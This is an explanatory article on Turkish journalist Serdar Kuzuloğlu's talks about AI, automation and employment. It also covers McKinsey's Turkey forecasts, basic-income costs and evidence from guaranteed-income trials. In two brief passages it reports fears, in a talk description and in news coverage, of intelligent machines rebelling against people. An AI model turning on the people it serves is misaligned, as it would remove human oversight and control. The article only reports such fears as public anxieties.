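# Serdar Kuzuloğlu on artificial intelligence, automation and the future of work

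## Who Serdar Kuzuloğlu is and where his views are recorded

M. Serdar Kuzuloğlu is a Turkish journalist, broadcaster and public speaker who has covered the internet and digital technology since the mid-1990s. Through a speakers' agency, he offers companies talks on artificial intelligence (AI), automation, and how both may affect jobs. He takes part in a long-running argument about whether new work makes up for the work machines take over. The argument goes back to early nineteenth-century England, where textile workers smashed the machines that threatened their trade. For most of its history it was about jobs in fields and factories, but AI has extended it to office and professional work.

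### Career

Kuzuloğlu started out in 1995 on the founding team of the newspaper Posta and edited its science and technology page until 1996, according to *M. Serdar Kuzuloglu*, a promotional profile by his agency, Speaker Agency. In 1997 he became technology editor of Radikal. The agency also counts him in that paper's founding team, although its first issue came out in October 1996. Radikal was a liberal Istanbul daily with a small circulation, around 25,000 in 2013, but considerable influence, much of it due to its columnists. Kuzuloğlu created a page for it about the internet, "Sanal Alem" ("Virtual World"), which the paper began to distribute as a separate supplement in 1998.

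He then presented a radio programme, "Radyo Kozmos", in 2002 and again from 2004. The agency calls it the first Turkish podcast, and the Informatics Association of Turkey named it the best technology radio programme in 2005. He also presented two specialist television programmes, "Technosohbet" and "Bilişime Yön Verenler", and later "Sosyal Medya", about social media, on the state broadcaster TRT. From 2007, as a director at Doğan TV Holding, part of the group that owned Radikal, he digitised the content of its television and radio stations. In 2008 he set up his own content company, MYK Medya. He co-founded a certificate programme in new media at Kadir Has University in Istanbul and advises companies on digital strategy.

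So he has worked in the media industry as it dealt with digital technology, both as an editor and as a manager. This experience is useful for someone who talks about technology and work, but it does not make him an authority on factories or labour markets.

His only venture into politics was the Turkish Pirate Party movement, which he launched on 26 August 2009. Pirate parties, which began in Sweden, campaign for looser copyright, online privacy and an open internet. İsmail Hakkı Polat, who was working on a documentary about the Swedish party, answered Kuzuloğlu's call and helped him set up the Turkish one. Nearly 3,000 people had been in touch with the movement by the end of the year, but it broke up in 2010 amid infighting and the difficulties of Turkish party law. Other people later revived it. Kuzuloğlu's role shows that he has been willing to campaign on technology as well as comment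 on it, but the movement focused on digital rights and free expression, so it is not evidence of his views on employment.

### What can still be traced

The agency's statement that Kuzuloğlu writes a weekly column on world trends for Radikal is out of date, because the paper has closed. It stopped printing in June 2014, continued as a website, and announced on 22 March 2016 that it was closing for financial reasons. Its columnists posted their farewells on 4 April, so his column ended by then, possibly earlier, since the date of his last piece is unclear. The agency mentions "Sosyal Medya" in the same sentence, so that programme cannot be treated as current either.

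It is unclear where he publishes now. The agency names no newspaper, magazine or channel after Radikal. His own website was online in 2009 and still online in December 2020, but it is not established whether he uses it today to write about AI.

The Radikal columns would have been the natural place to look for his opinions. He wrote every week about world trends, so he very likely discussed robots and jobs at some point. In July 2022 the paper's web domain lapsed and its online archive disappeared with it. Demirören Holding, which owns the rights, gave no explanation. The loss matters because a column has a date, a byline and usually an argument, while the traceable material on work has none of these, apart from a rough date in one case.

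Of the three remaining items, the one from 2009 is a post on his own website headlined "Türkiye Korsan Partisi kuruluyor!" (roughly, "Turkey's Pirate Party is taking shape!"). The other two are talk descriptions, the agency's published summaries of what a Kuzuloğlu talk covers.

| Date | Text | Subject | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2009 | Post on his own website | The coming Pirate Party | An excited announcement, to judge by the headline |
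| 2020 or later | Talk description, "Industry 4.0 and Automation" | Supply chains, robotic production, employment | Urgent; automation as something business cannot do without |
| Undated; online by November 2026 | Talk description, "Artificial Intelligence" | AI's effects on society, professions and marketing | Broad and speculative, with a promise of realism |

Only the first has an exact date, and it is not about work. No dated column, interview or recorded talk by Kuzuloğlu on automation or AI has been found. Some may well exist, since he has long worked in radio and television, but for now we know his views on the subject second-hand.

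### The vocabulary of the talks

Both talk descriptions rely on loosely used terms. Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before, as with a bottling line or a program that sorts invoices. Industry 4.0 is manufacturing run by connected machines, sensors and software, so named because it is presented as a fourth industrial revolution, after steam, electricity and computers. Sensors are the key part. An article on dark factories in Bilim ve Teknik (2020), the popular science magazine of Turkey's state research council, explained that sensors measure the physical properties of objects and turn the measurements into numbers, which other devices can then use over the internet.

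A dark factory has almost no people on the floor, so it can run with the lights off. The magazine traces the idea to "Autofac", a 1955 story by the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick, in which robots even decide what to make and which material to use. The term normally describes a factory where people still choose the product and design the process, but hardly anyone stands beside the machines.

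Replacement means that a machine does a worker's tasks, so an employer needs fewer workers for the same output. Assistance means that a machine does part of a job and the worker who remains gets more done. The two can overlap. Suppose ten clerks handle 1,000 insurance claims a day, and new software lets each clerk handle twice as many. If the number of claims also doubles, all ten keep their jobs. If it stays at 1,000, five clerks are enough, so the software assists those five and replaces the other five. A person who says that AI will "help" a profession has therefore not said whether the profession will shrink, which depends on how much more of its work customers want.

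Özer, a member of the Turkish parliament's education commission, and Perc, a researcher at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, draw a related distinction in AI policy between an "automation path" and a "human-complementary" one for whole economies. They accept that a country can benefit from automation, but argue that productivity and welfare can rise further if it also works to narrow differences in skill and create new jobs. On this view, whether machines replace workers or assist them depends partly on policy, so a forecast that considers only the technology is incomplete.

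### Has his tone changed?

It is unclear whether Kuzuloğlu has grown more or less worried about machines and work as AI has improved, though the two talk descriptions differ in mood.

The automation talk starts from the pandemic. The agency calls the coronavirus that "marked 2020" a health crisis and "much more than that", because it exposed how far commerce depends on unbroken supply, traceable logistics and efficient manufacturing. The agency then presents automation as the remedy, the "new order" that technologists had been describing for years. The questions it raises include whether a future without automation is possible, what threats arise without the technology, and whether Industry 4.0 simply means unemployment. An article in *Bilim ve Teknik* from the same period was blunter. It listed gains, including lower labour costs and fewer accidents, and then gave unemployment as a negative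 consequence.

The agency begins its description of the AI talk with ancient Greece, remarking that the fear of a being cleverer than humans is nothing new. It then asks whether intelligent machines will keep serving people or rebel and, more practically, "what will all these people do for work?" once intelligence is plentiful and cheap. It promises a "realistic, business-focused look" but doesn't present a crisis or a remedy. The topics range much more widely than in the automation talk and include social class, citizenship and morality. The talk also covers customers, marketing and brands, as expected of a talk that companies pay for.

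The evidence is too thin to show that Kuzuloğlu moved from confidence in 2020 to unease later on. The AI text is undated and could be older than the automation text. It doesn't mention ChatGPT or any other product, which would be a little surprising in something written after 2022, but a summary meant to last for years might leave product names out on purpose. The subjects also differ, and any speaker, in any year, would naturally discuss supply chains in a talk about factories in a pandemic and what is left for humans in a talk about machine intelligence.

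In the stored copy from January 2026, Speaker Agency's *M. Serdar Kuzuloglu* lists ten talk titles, with "Industry 4.0 and Automation" first and "Artificial Intelligence" second. In the November copy, AI is first and automation is fourth, behind the cybersecurity talk and a new entry, "New World, New Consumer, New Company". The biography, including the mention of his Radikal column, is the same in both. The new order probably reflects what clients were asking for in 2026. The January copy has no summaries of the talks, so it is unclear whether the agency rewrote the AI talk during the year or only moved it up the list. There are too few dated texts to show whether Kuzuloğlu's tone changed.

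### How far to trust the talk descriptions

The talk descriptions are unsigned advertisements, and the wording could be Kuzuloğlu's own, a copywriter's, or a mixture. The agency also seems to have assembled the profile over many years. The "current" posts in the biography date from 2016 or earlier, while the automation talk cannot be earlier than 2020. The summary of his tourism talk doesn't mention the pandemic, which would be odd if it were written in 2020 or soon after. Some parts of the profile may therefore not reflect what he thinks today.

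The bigger difficulty is that the agency's summaries rely heavily on questions. Seven of the nine points under the AI talk are questions or contain one, and the same is true of five of the eight under the automation talk. An agency has good reason to write this way, since an open question draws an audience without committing the speaker to a position. Kuzuloğlu presumably gives answers on stage, but the summaries don't include them, so a question such as whether AI will replace experts doesn't show what he thinks, or whether he takes a position at all.

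The agency does make some flat statements, for instance that Western firms which relied on cheap labour in the East are using automation to bring manufacturing closer to home. In the summary of a talk on finance, it answers one of its own questions with a "No" to banking without branches. Such statements are the best evidence of his position, though they are secondhand. The questions are good evidence only of what he, or the agency, expects a business audience to be anxious about.

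Those anxieties are familiar in Turkey. *Yapay Zekâ Haberleri Aracılığıyla Medyada Distopyanın İnşası ve Hegemonik Etkileri* (Kaprol, 2024) is a study of fear in Turkish news about ChatGPT. Kaprol describes coverage that dwells on lost jobs, threats to privacy and even an AI revolt, and argues that such coverage could prejudice the public against the technology's benefits. The agency opens the AI talk with two of the same fears, rebellion and the loss of work, and then presents Kuzuloğlu as the calmer voice.

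## Which jobs he expects machines to take over or assist

In its description of Kuzuloğlu's AI talk, Speaker Agency asks whether AI will give today's experts "superpowers" or replace them, and then asks about "the shades between black and white". This suggests that the talk covers a range of outcomes between those two. The agency doesn't say where any profession falls in that range.

The other talks cover particular occupations, though none puts a number or a date on a job.

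| Workers | What the talk descriptions contain | Asserted or asked |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Western firms automate and bring manufacturing closer to home | Asserted |
| Factory workers | Whether Industry 4.0 simply means unemployment | Asked |
| Warehouse workers | "Next-generation solutions" in logistics | A topic only |
| Office workers | Whether automation concerns only blue-collar workers, under the heading "Stains on the white collar" | Asked, though the heading hints at a "no" |
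| Doctors and surgeons | Patients multiply while a doctor's capacity stays the same | Asserted |
| Doctors and surgeons | Whether AI will become their indispensable assistant | Asked |
| Bank and insurance staff | Banking without branches and insurance without agents are not possible | Asserted |
| Restaurant and hotel workers | Effects of automation on the service sector | A topic only |
| Artists and fashion designers | "Possible impact" of AI | A topic only |

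The line about banks is the closest he comes to a forecast about jobs, and it predicts that something will survive.

### Superpowers or replacement

The case for superpowers rests on the fact that a job consists of many tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Working Life in Türkiye* (Aktuğ, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist. Software can analyse the scans, leaving the radiologist more time for difficult consultations, treatment planning and work with other specialists. Aktuğ thinks it unrealistic to expect AI to take over a whole job unless the work is repetitive, doesn't depend on what other departments are doing, takes little time, and allows mistakes that are easy to undo. Data entry, payroll and basic accounting come close to meeting these conditions, but radiology doesn't because mistakes have serious consequences.

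Aktuğ adds that radiology attracts about 78% of investment in AI-based medical equipment, yet demand for radiologists remains relatively high. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the investment figure doesn't measure how much of a radiologist's day the software takes over, and an ageing population would keep demand up anyway.

The case for replacing professionals with machines starts from the idea that customers want a good result and don't necessarily care who produces it. A patient wants the right diagnosis, for example, and a client wants an enforceable contract. Bilim ve Teknik's *Geleceğin Meslekleri* (2021) ("Professions of the Future") starts from a similar idea, taken from Richard and Daniel Susskind, who ask how a society distributes its expertise. Besides professions, a society could use software to do this.

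Aktuğ's point about serious mistakes favours machines when they make fewer of them than people do. McKinsey's report on Turkey, *Future of Work* (2020), cited a neural network that beat dermatologists at identifying cancerous skin lesions by sight alone. If software did as well in ordinary clinics, the seriousness of a mistake would be a reason to trust it over the doctor.

If AI makes senior staff more capable, there may also be fewer openings for juniors. A lawyer whose software summarises thousands of pages of contracts has less need for a trainee to read them. Aktuğ cites figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, that show a decline in entry-level jobs in the United States, and he links the decline to AI. But employers also stop hiring beginners when borrowing becomes expensive or when they hired too many people in earlier years. One would have to compare jobs that AI can do with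 jobs it can't, in similar firms over the same period, to attribute the decline to AI with any confidence.

As with the insurance clerks whose software doubled their output, the outcome depends on whether demand grows enough to keep everyone employed. Lower prices can raise demand. Suppose wages are a firm's only cost, competition forces it to pass on every saving, and AI doubles what each worker produces. The price then halves, and if customers buy twice as much, employment stays the same.

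Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If output per worker is multiplied by *a* and the elasticity is a constant *e*, employment is multiplied by *a*^(*e* − 1). If output per worker doubles, employment falls by about 29% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 41% with an elasticity of 1.5.

Real firms have costs besides wages, which makes the test harder to pass. Where wages are half of all costs, doubling output per worker cuts the price by only a quarter, but sales must still double to keep everyone on. Assistance is therefore safest for workers whose customers already want more than they can get. It is least safe in work like payroll, because companies don't need more payslips when the price falls.

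### The occupations he names

Doctors look well placed on this test. In presenting Kuzuloğlu's talk on digital health, the agency cites nearly 15,000 defined diseases, a growing number of patients and only 24 hours in a day. If that is right, doctors will spend any hour AI saves on the next patient. McKinsey expected the Turkish workforce in health and care services to grow by 40% by 2030, partly because the population is ageing. However, a need for care creates jobs only if somebody pays for it, and a hospital on a fixed budget could use the saved hours to hire fewer doctors. Other hospital staff are more exposed. Aktuğ lists appointment secretaries and insurance claims clerks among the people whose tasks software can take over.

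The "No" to banking without branches is wrong if taken literally, because banks without branches already operate in Turkey and elsewhere. A more generous reading is that most customers will still want to see a person for some things, and the agency does go on to ask where the "middle form" lies. That would still leave the number of jobs uncertain, because a bank could keep one branch in each district and close the rest. Aktuğ's examples of automation in banking are credit scoring and fraud detection, which threaten the jobs of analysts and investigators who may never meet a customer, even if branches survive.

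On the question under "Stains on the white collar", it is now fairly clear that automation affects office workers in general, as well as factory workers. Aktuğ's examples include software that enters and reconciles invoices in seconds, machine translation, and call-centre systems that transcribe calls and draft replies. Women hold many of the routine office jobs, and only about 34% of Turkish women are in the labour force, so automating those jobs could undo some of the progress women have made.

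Expectations about this kind of work have also changed quickly. In 2020 McKinsey split a customer service representative's job into more than 20 activities. It thought machines could handle stock control and sales reports, but saw little scope for automating personal product advice. By 2025 Aktuğ was listing round-the-clock chatbots as a substitute for live customer representatives.

In factories and warehouses, driverless vehicles and route-planning software threaten the jobs of forklift operators and shipment planners, while sensors that predict machine breakdowns help repair technicians. McKinsey thought that packaging and production planning were easy to automate, but that managing a production team was much harder to automate.

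Kuzuloğlu's talks list restaurants and hotels only as a topic. McKinsey expected their workforce in Turkey to grow by 20% by 2030, and the retail workforce by 30%, as people ate out, travelled and shopped more. The forecast, published in January 2020, just before the pandemic shut restaurants and hotels, was as much about spending as about machines. The retail workforce can grow even as machines replace some workers. Kuzuloğlu's retail talk covers checkout-free shopping, and Aktuğ lists cashiers among the workers machines could replace.

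Evidence is scarcest for artists and fashion designers. Aktuğ's closest example is game design, where software generates content and the designer benefits. That benefit may not extend to art or fashion. If AI makes pictures almost free, people still won't have more time to look at them, so the extra supply could lower illustrators' earnings.

### The forecast of 7.6 million lost jobs

One alarming figure for Turkey as a whole has been widely repeated, including in the news site Al-Ain's headline *Dijitalleşme gelecek 10 yılda 7.6 milyon kişiyi işsiz bırakacak* ("Digitalisation will leave 7.6 million people unemployed in the next 10 years"). The figure comes from the 2020 McKinsey report, but the report's forecast was quite different.

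McKinsey divided 800 occupations into 2,000 activities and estimated the share of working hours that machines could take over. It assumed that Turkey would reach an average automation level of 20–25% by 2030. On that assumption, 7.6 million jobs could disappear and 8.9 million could appear as productivity, incomes and demand for services grew. A further 1.8 million could come from occupations that didn't exist yet, such as AI-assisted healthcare technicians. The net gain would be 3.1 million jobs, on top of the 33.3 million in McKinsey's 2030 baseline.

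The 7.6 million is about 23% of that baseline, which is within the automation level McKinsey assumed, so the figure seems to be mostly that assumption converted from hours into jobs. If machines take over 23% of the hours, people no longer have to do that work, but whether employers then cut staff depends on demand.

McKinsey expected 7.6 million people to move to different work rather than become unemployed. Of these, 5.6 million would improve their skills and change roles, and 2 million would retrain for another sector or occupation. Another 21.1 million would keep their jobs but learn new skills, and 7.7 million newcomers would join them. These groups add up to 36.4 million, the number of jobs in the forecast. Everyone has work because McKinsey assumed that the retraining would succeed. That is optimistic for Turkey, which according to Aktuğ has one of the lowest rates of adult education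 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Employment has grown since then, from 28 million when the forecast came out, according to Al-Ain, to 31 million in a later report by Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but they don't suggest a collapse. They also can't show how many jobs machines have removed, because gains in some occupations can offset large losses in others. Population growth could also have raised the total without technology playing a part.

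Daily Sabah's figure comes from a report on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The report estimated that 55% of Turkish jobs would benefit from the technology, 41% would not be exposed to automation, and 4%, or roughly 1 million, would change partly or completely. It also projected a 5% gain in annual output within a decade. Implement Consulting Group's *The Economic Opportunity of AI in Türkiye* made the same projection and is probably the original source.

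McKinsey's figure of 7.6 million covers all automation, including robots, while the later figure of one million covers only generative AI, so the two aren't directly comparable. The later estimate also lists 17 million jobs as benefiting, but the number of people doing a job can shrink even when the job benefits.

Global forecasts similarly show job losses outweighed by gains. *Future of Jobs by 2030*, a presentation from TÜSİAD, Turkey's main big-business association, gives a worldwide forecast in which new jobs equal 14% of today's total and lost jobs equal 8%, a net gain of 78 million. These figures include the effects of ageing populations, the green transition and trade tensions, so they are not a forecast of AI's effect alone.

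### Three futures for Turkey

Aktuğ describes three scenarios for how the change could go, which differ mainly in what the government does over the next 10 to 20 years. They first appeared in Turkish, in the Turkish foundation INGEV's *Türkiye'de Yapay Zekâ ve Çalışma Hayatının Geleceği* (2025).

In "Deepening Inequality", the state leaves everything to the market. Large firms automate and lay off workers in manufacturing, textiles and administration, and these workers have nowhere to retrain. A small elite in Istanbul and Ankara earns internationally competitive salaries, while most people end up in low-paid service jobs or informal work, and talented people leave the country.

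Aktuğ considers "A Divided Future" the most likely scenario. In it, the state supports high technology with grants and technology parks but doesn't fix the schools or help small firms to digitise. Car makers and other exporters become more competitive with a much smaller and more skilled workforce. Start-ups do well in the big cities. Workers in small shops and services come under pressure from automation and foreign competition, and many end up in the informal economy.

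In the optimistic scenario, "Digital Leap", the state helps small firms buy basic business software, retrains displaced workers and extends social protection to freelancers. Small firms become competitive and create millions of better jobs.

Small firms provide about 72% of Turkish employment, but few of them are ready for AI. In 2023 only about 24% of Turkish businesses used enterprise resource planning software, which keeps a firm's orders, stock and accounts in one system, compared with about 40% in the European Union. A workshop that still runs on paper is unlikely to automate soon, but it has to compete with firms that do. A machinist in a small textile workshop could lose her job if a larger rival uses robots to undercut her employer.

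The scenarios are informed guesses, based on existing studies and a workshop with people from more than thirty institutions. Aktuğ attaches no probabilities to them, so "most likely" is a judgement. Even in the optimistic scenario, the software that would make small firms competitive would also do much of their bookkeepers' work, and Aktuğ puts basic accounting among the jobs at greatest risk.

A bigger gap is that the three scenarios differ in policy but involve much the same technology. Highly skilled technical workers do well in all three. None covers what would happen if AI became good enough to replace those workers too, although that is half of the question Kuzuloğlu asks his audiences.

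### Will factories come back from low-wage countries?

Kuzuloğlu's most definite claim about industry in the agency's summary is that automation is bringing Western manufacturing closer to home. The reasoning is that when a product needs less labour, labour costs matter less and the distance it has to travel matters more.

Suppose a European retailer can buy a shirt from Asia, Turkey or Western Europe, where hourly wages are €3, €8 and €20 respectively. Transport and delay add €4, €1 and nothing, while materials and machines cost the same everywhere. These invented figures illustrate how the advantage could move.

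| Labour per shirt | Asia | Turkey | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | €7.00 | €9.00 | €20.00 |
| 15 minutes | €4.75 | €3.00 | €5.00 |
| 3 minutes | €4.15 | €1.40 | €1.00 |

With little automation, Asia is cheapest. With a moderate amount, Turkey is the best location because it is close to the customer and still cheaper than Western Europe. With nearly full automation, close to a dark factory, wages hardly matter and production returns to Western Europe. Asian factories can buy the same machines, but the table already accounts for that. In reality, Asia might keep other advantages, such as cheaper energy or a dense network of suppliers.

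Automation could therefore help Turkish factories for a while and then hurt them. The country is exposed because, as Aktuğ points out, much of its manufacturing and exporting is in fields such as textiles and basic assembly, which add little value and are easier to automate.

Even the favourable stage might not bring many jobs. In the example, a Turkish factory that cuts the labour in a shirt from 60 minutes to 15 must sell four times as many shirts to keep the same number of workers. Aktuğ's most likely scenario for the car industry is similar, with stronger exports and a much smaller workforce. That scenario is a projection, not a count of factories that have moved, and the agency gives no examples or figures for its own claim. The claim is plausible about where goods will be made, but a returning factory may employ only a fraction of the people who worked in the one it replaced.

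## How people could live if machines do more of the work

In its summary of Kuzuloğlu's automation talk, Speaker Agency asks whether goods and services exist "to create jobs or to sustain life". Much of the worry about machines assumes the first. Making the same bread with half the staff is a gain if a bakery's purpose is to feed people, but a loss if its purpose is to employ bakers. The difficulty is that bakeries pay wages to get bread baked, and bakers need those wages to buy it.

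The talk summaries offer a possible way around this, again only as questions. One question is whether a new way of life could emerge if automation made products cheaper and people also had a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement. Another is whether "work done only to earn money" could end. Together, the questions suggest an argument that machines would make goods cheaply, the payment would let people without wages buy them, and nobody would have to take a job just to get by. It is unclear how much of this Kuzuloğlu believes.

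### Cheaper goods

Automation lowers some prices much more than others. Machines can help to build flats, but they can't make more land in central Istanbul, so rent there may fall less than the price of things machines can produce. Suppose a household spends 30% of its budget on rent and the rest on such things. If their price halves and rent stays the same, the household's cost of living falls by 35%, but rent then takes about 46% of its spending.

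It also matters who gets the extra output. Karaca (2022), in *Teknolojinin İlerici Potansiyeli ve Emeğin Dönüşümü* ("Technology's Progressive Potential and the Transformation of Labour"), gives the example of a city that builds mostly luxury homes, which many workers could never afford no matter how many were built. Firms also hold back supply to protect their prices. The fashion house Burberry, for example, burned $38 million worth of its own products.

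The state could therefore provide some necessities directly instead of handing out cash. The British writer Aaron Bastani proposes "universal basic services", with publicly owned water, electricity and railways that are free or very cheap to use, and help to bring down housing costs. Karaca finds this more thorough than a basic income, but rejects Bastani's belief that technology will make resources practically unlimited.

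### What a basic income would cost Turkey

Murat and Şengül (2023), in *Yapay Zekânın İstihdama Yönelik Etkileri* ("The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Employment"), argue for a basic income as a response to AI. They cite a study in which labour's share of national income fell significantly in 38 of 56 countries. They expect that share to keep falling if machines do more of the work, until people can't afford what the machines make. They doubt that retraining and ordinary welfare will be enough, so they want the state to restore people's purchasing power.

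Karaca retells an old anecdote with the same point. A Ford boss shows the union leader Walter Reuther some new robots and asks how Reuther will get them to pay union dues, and Reuther asks how the boss will get them to buy cars.

Turkey has about 86 million people. Paying each of them 10,000 lira a month, a little over a third of the net minimum wage at the start of 2026, would cost about 10.3 trillion lira a year. That is about 54% of the roughly 19 trillion lira of spending the central government budgeted for 2026. Leaving out children, who make up about a quarter of the population, would reduce the cost to about 7.7 trillion lira.

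Taxpayers would get much of that money back, so the gross figure overstates the burden. If a flat tax on all income paid for the scheme, the rate would have to equal the payment divided by average income per person. With an average income of 40,000 lira a month (an invented figure), the rate would be 25%, on top of existing taxes. Someone with 20,000 lira would pay 5,000, receive 10,000 and gain 5,000. Someone with 80,000 would pay 20,000, receive 10,000 and lose 10,000. Everyone with an above-average income would lose money overall, and the political difficulty depends more on who those people are than on the gross cost.

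AI could make that tax harder to collect. If income moves from wages to profits, the tax has to be collected from profits, and many of the biggest AI companies are American. White (2025), in *From innovation to inequality*, notes that AI leaders are among the strongest advocates of a basic income, but that any such policy must also address who owns and regulates the technology companies. Turkey has less power over the ownership and regulation of these companies than the United States does.

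Murat and Şengül are too optimistic about funding. They cite a *Financial Times* calculation that giving 64 million people in Britain £10 a day would cost £264 billion, but it works out at about £234 billion. They suggest the money could come from social security spending, which they put at 217 billion (in dollars, though the comparison only makes sense in pounds). That would not quite cover even the lower sum, and many pensioners and disabled people would get much less than they do now.

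Their other sources of money vary a lot in size. A US carbon tax of $15 a ton would raise $117 billion a year, or less than $30 a month for each American. A 5% annual tax on American land, worth $23 trillion, would raise about $280 a month for each American, though it would also lower land prices, which would reduce the revenue.

Supporters of a basic income have a better answer on inflation. A basic income funded by taxes moves money between people instead of adding new money, so it need not raise prices generally. It could still raise the price of things in short supply, such as rented flats. If the Turkish government printed the money instead, rising prices would soon reduce what the 10,000 lira could buy.

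### Would people stop working?

Murat and Şengül say that studies since the 1970s have found that basic income has very little effect on people's willingness to work. They cite a survey before Switzerland's 2016 referendum on basic income, in which only 2% of respondents said they would stop working. But people don't always do what they tell pollsters, so experiments are better evidence.

One of the largest was the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois, which ran from 2020 to 2023 and was backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its 3,000 participants had low incomes and were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. The trial gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the other 2,000, who were the comparison group. White writes that it gave 3,000 people $1,000 a month, but 3,000 was the total number of participants.

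Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). People who got the full payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked about 1.3 hours less a week, or roughly eight working days a year. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, a drop of about 12 cents for each dollar of the $12,000 a year they received. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the quality of their jobs did not improve.

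So people worked less, but few stopped working. This suggests that the fear of mass idleness is exaggerated, but it also counts against the hope that cash alone would move people into more satisfying jobs.

A permanent national scheme could turn out differently. People who know that the money will stop in three years have good reason to keep their jobs, while a lifelong payment might change what they study or when they retire. But a temporary payment is also a good opportunity to take time off, so the trial could instead overstate how much a permanent scheme would reduce work. The participants did not pay higher taxes to fund the scheme. And with only 1,000 recipients across two large states, employers had no need to raise wages for unpleasant jobs and landlords had no reason to raise rents. The trial also took place when most people who wanted a job could find one, so we can learn little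 from it about life after machines have taken most of the jobs.

Evidence from poorer countries is more encouraging, although it concerns a different question. Murat and Şengül describe a pilot in India that paid more than 6,000 villagers a small income for 12 to 18 months. Debts fell in 12.5% of households in the villages that received payments, compared with 4.6% in villages that didn't. Debtors who couldn't repay often had to work in a landowner's fields on the landowner's terms. With some savings, many could plant their own crops.

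That comes close to ending work done only for money, but the villagers kept working. A small payment was enough because it freed them from a particular debt. In a Turkish city, 10,000 lira a month might let a worker turn down the worst job on offer, but it would hardly let her live without a job. A payment large enough to make all paid work optional would cost far more than the example above.

### Creativity or uselessness

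In the AI talk, the agency contrasts "a golden age of creativity" with "the nightmare of 'useless people'". The inner quotation marks suggest that "useless people" is a borrowed phrase, most likely from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, though the agency doesn't name him. In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, Harari wrote of a "useless class" of people who would be unemployable as well as unemployed. Koşar (2024), in *Otomasyon ve İş-Sonrası Toplum Kuramları* ("Automation and Theories of Post-Work Society"), similarly sums up Harari's warning that people would lose their function as well as their jobs.

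Harari uses "useless" to mean unneeded by the economy and the state, not worthless. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has to give their demands some weight. People who live on a state payment have less leverage, however generous the payment is. Many people could also feel useless even if everyone were paid well. Almeida and Ponce Bertello (2025) argue in *Universal basic income as a new social contract* that the social and psychological sides of a basic income need attention as well as the economics.

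Karaca tests the hope of a creative age by imagining a car factory where automation lets 10 workers do the work of 100. Of the 90 who leave, 30 find transport jobs carrying parcels up the stairs of apartment blocks, which last until robots can climb stairs. Perhaps two of them then use a basic income to become painters. Karaca asks whether the market would let even those two live better as artists, and what would happen to everyone else.

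The market for art may be getting worse. In *Choosing Your Field of Study in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Yanıkoğlu points to AI systems that compose music and to "virtual artists" with large followings. White explains how this can hurt musicians even if nobody stops listening to them. Streaming services pay artists according to their share of all streams, so an artist with 1 million of 100 million streams gets 1% of the money. If AI songs add 25 million streams and the total payout stays the same, the artist's share falls to 0.8%, a pay cut of a fifth. Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in a single year.

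This is a bigger problem for people who want to earn a living from art than for those who just want to make it. Someone with a secure income could enjoy painting for thirty years without being good at it. A golden age of creativity is therefore more plausible as a change in how people spend their time than as a new source of jobs.

### Shorter hours instead

Karaca would rather cut working hours than pay a basic income. Karaca thinks a basic income fits the present economy, which is why the free-market economist Milton Friedman and the businessman Elon Musk could both support it. It lets the owners of the machines keep deciding what to produce. Work also gives people ties to others and a chance to solve problems, and Karaca thinks a society without work would be worse off. Shorter hours would share out the remaining work and give everyone time to learn and create.

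If the car factory kept all 100 workers without making more cars, their week would fall from 40 hours to four. At the same weekly pay, the owner would have bought the machines and saved nothing on wages, which is why employers resist. The gains are easier to share if hours fall by less. Suppose output per hour doubles and the week falls from 40 hours to 30 on the same weekly pay. Each worker then makes 50% more cars, and the labour cost of each car falls by a third. Everyone keeps their job as long as customers buy the extra cars.

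Karaca accepts that shorter hours conflict with profit in the long run, but sees this as an advantage of the proposal because it keeps people thinking about an alternative to capitalism. Readers who don't want to replace capitalism may still find the smaller version attractive. Its main weakness in Turkey is that a legal limit on hours, such as the existing 45-hour limit on the normal working week, does little for informal workers or the self-employed.

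Karaca also claims that working hours in rich countries have tended to rise since the 1970s, despite huge gains in productivity. This is wrong as a general statement. Average annual hours per worker have fallen substantially in Germany, France and Japan, partly because more people work part-time. That helps Karaca's case, since it shows that hours can fall without economic collapse.

Workers who lose their trade to a machine also need free time to learn another. No advice from Kuzuloğlu has been found on what workers or students should learn or what schools should teach.

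### Is work disappearing at all?

Koşar thinks much of this debate wrongly assumes that automation will remove people almost entirely from production, as "post-work" theorists such as Bastani and the American writer Jeremy Rifkin expect. Koşar argues that firms invest the profits from automation in expanding, and so hire again. Rifkin expected automation to cut the labour needed in American warehouses by 25% during the 1990s, but warehouse jobs grew by 27%. South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country, yet by Koşar's figures employment there grew by over 40% between 2000 and 2023, while the population grew by under 10%.

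Cheap labour also slows automation. A textile worker in Germany costs an employer about 30 times as much as one in Bangladesh, so many firms find it more profitable to move the sewing than to automate it. Koşar sees the real danger as more work on worse terms. People take second jobs, keep working on their phones in the evening, and accept low pay under the threat of unemployment.

There is good evidence that jobs have survived, but it doesn't establish what will happen next. Koşar counts about 1 billion wage and salary earners worldwide in 1991 and more than 1.75 billion in 2021. White finds that the proportion of eligible people in work fell from about 62% to 58% between 1991 and 2024. Both can be true because the population grew, and longer schooling and ageing probably explain part of the fall. Koşar's figures also stop in 2023 and mostly concern robots, so they are a weak guide to the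 effects of software that does office work. The claim that work is intensifying has weaker support, since hours have fallen in several rich countries.

If Koşar is right, a basic income would mainly go to people who still have jobs. It would top up low wages and make it easier to refuse a bad employer, as it did for the villagers in India. This would require a smaller payment than replacing wages altogether.
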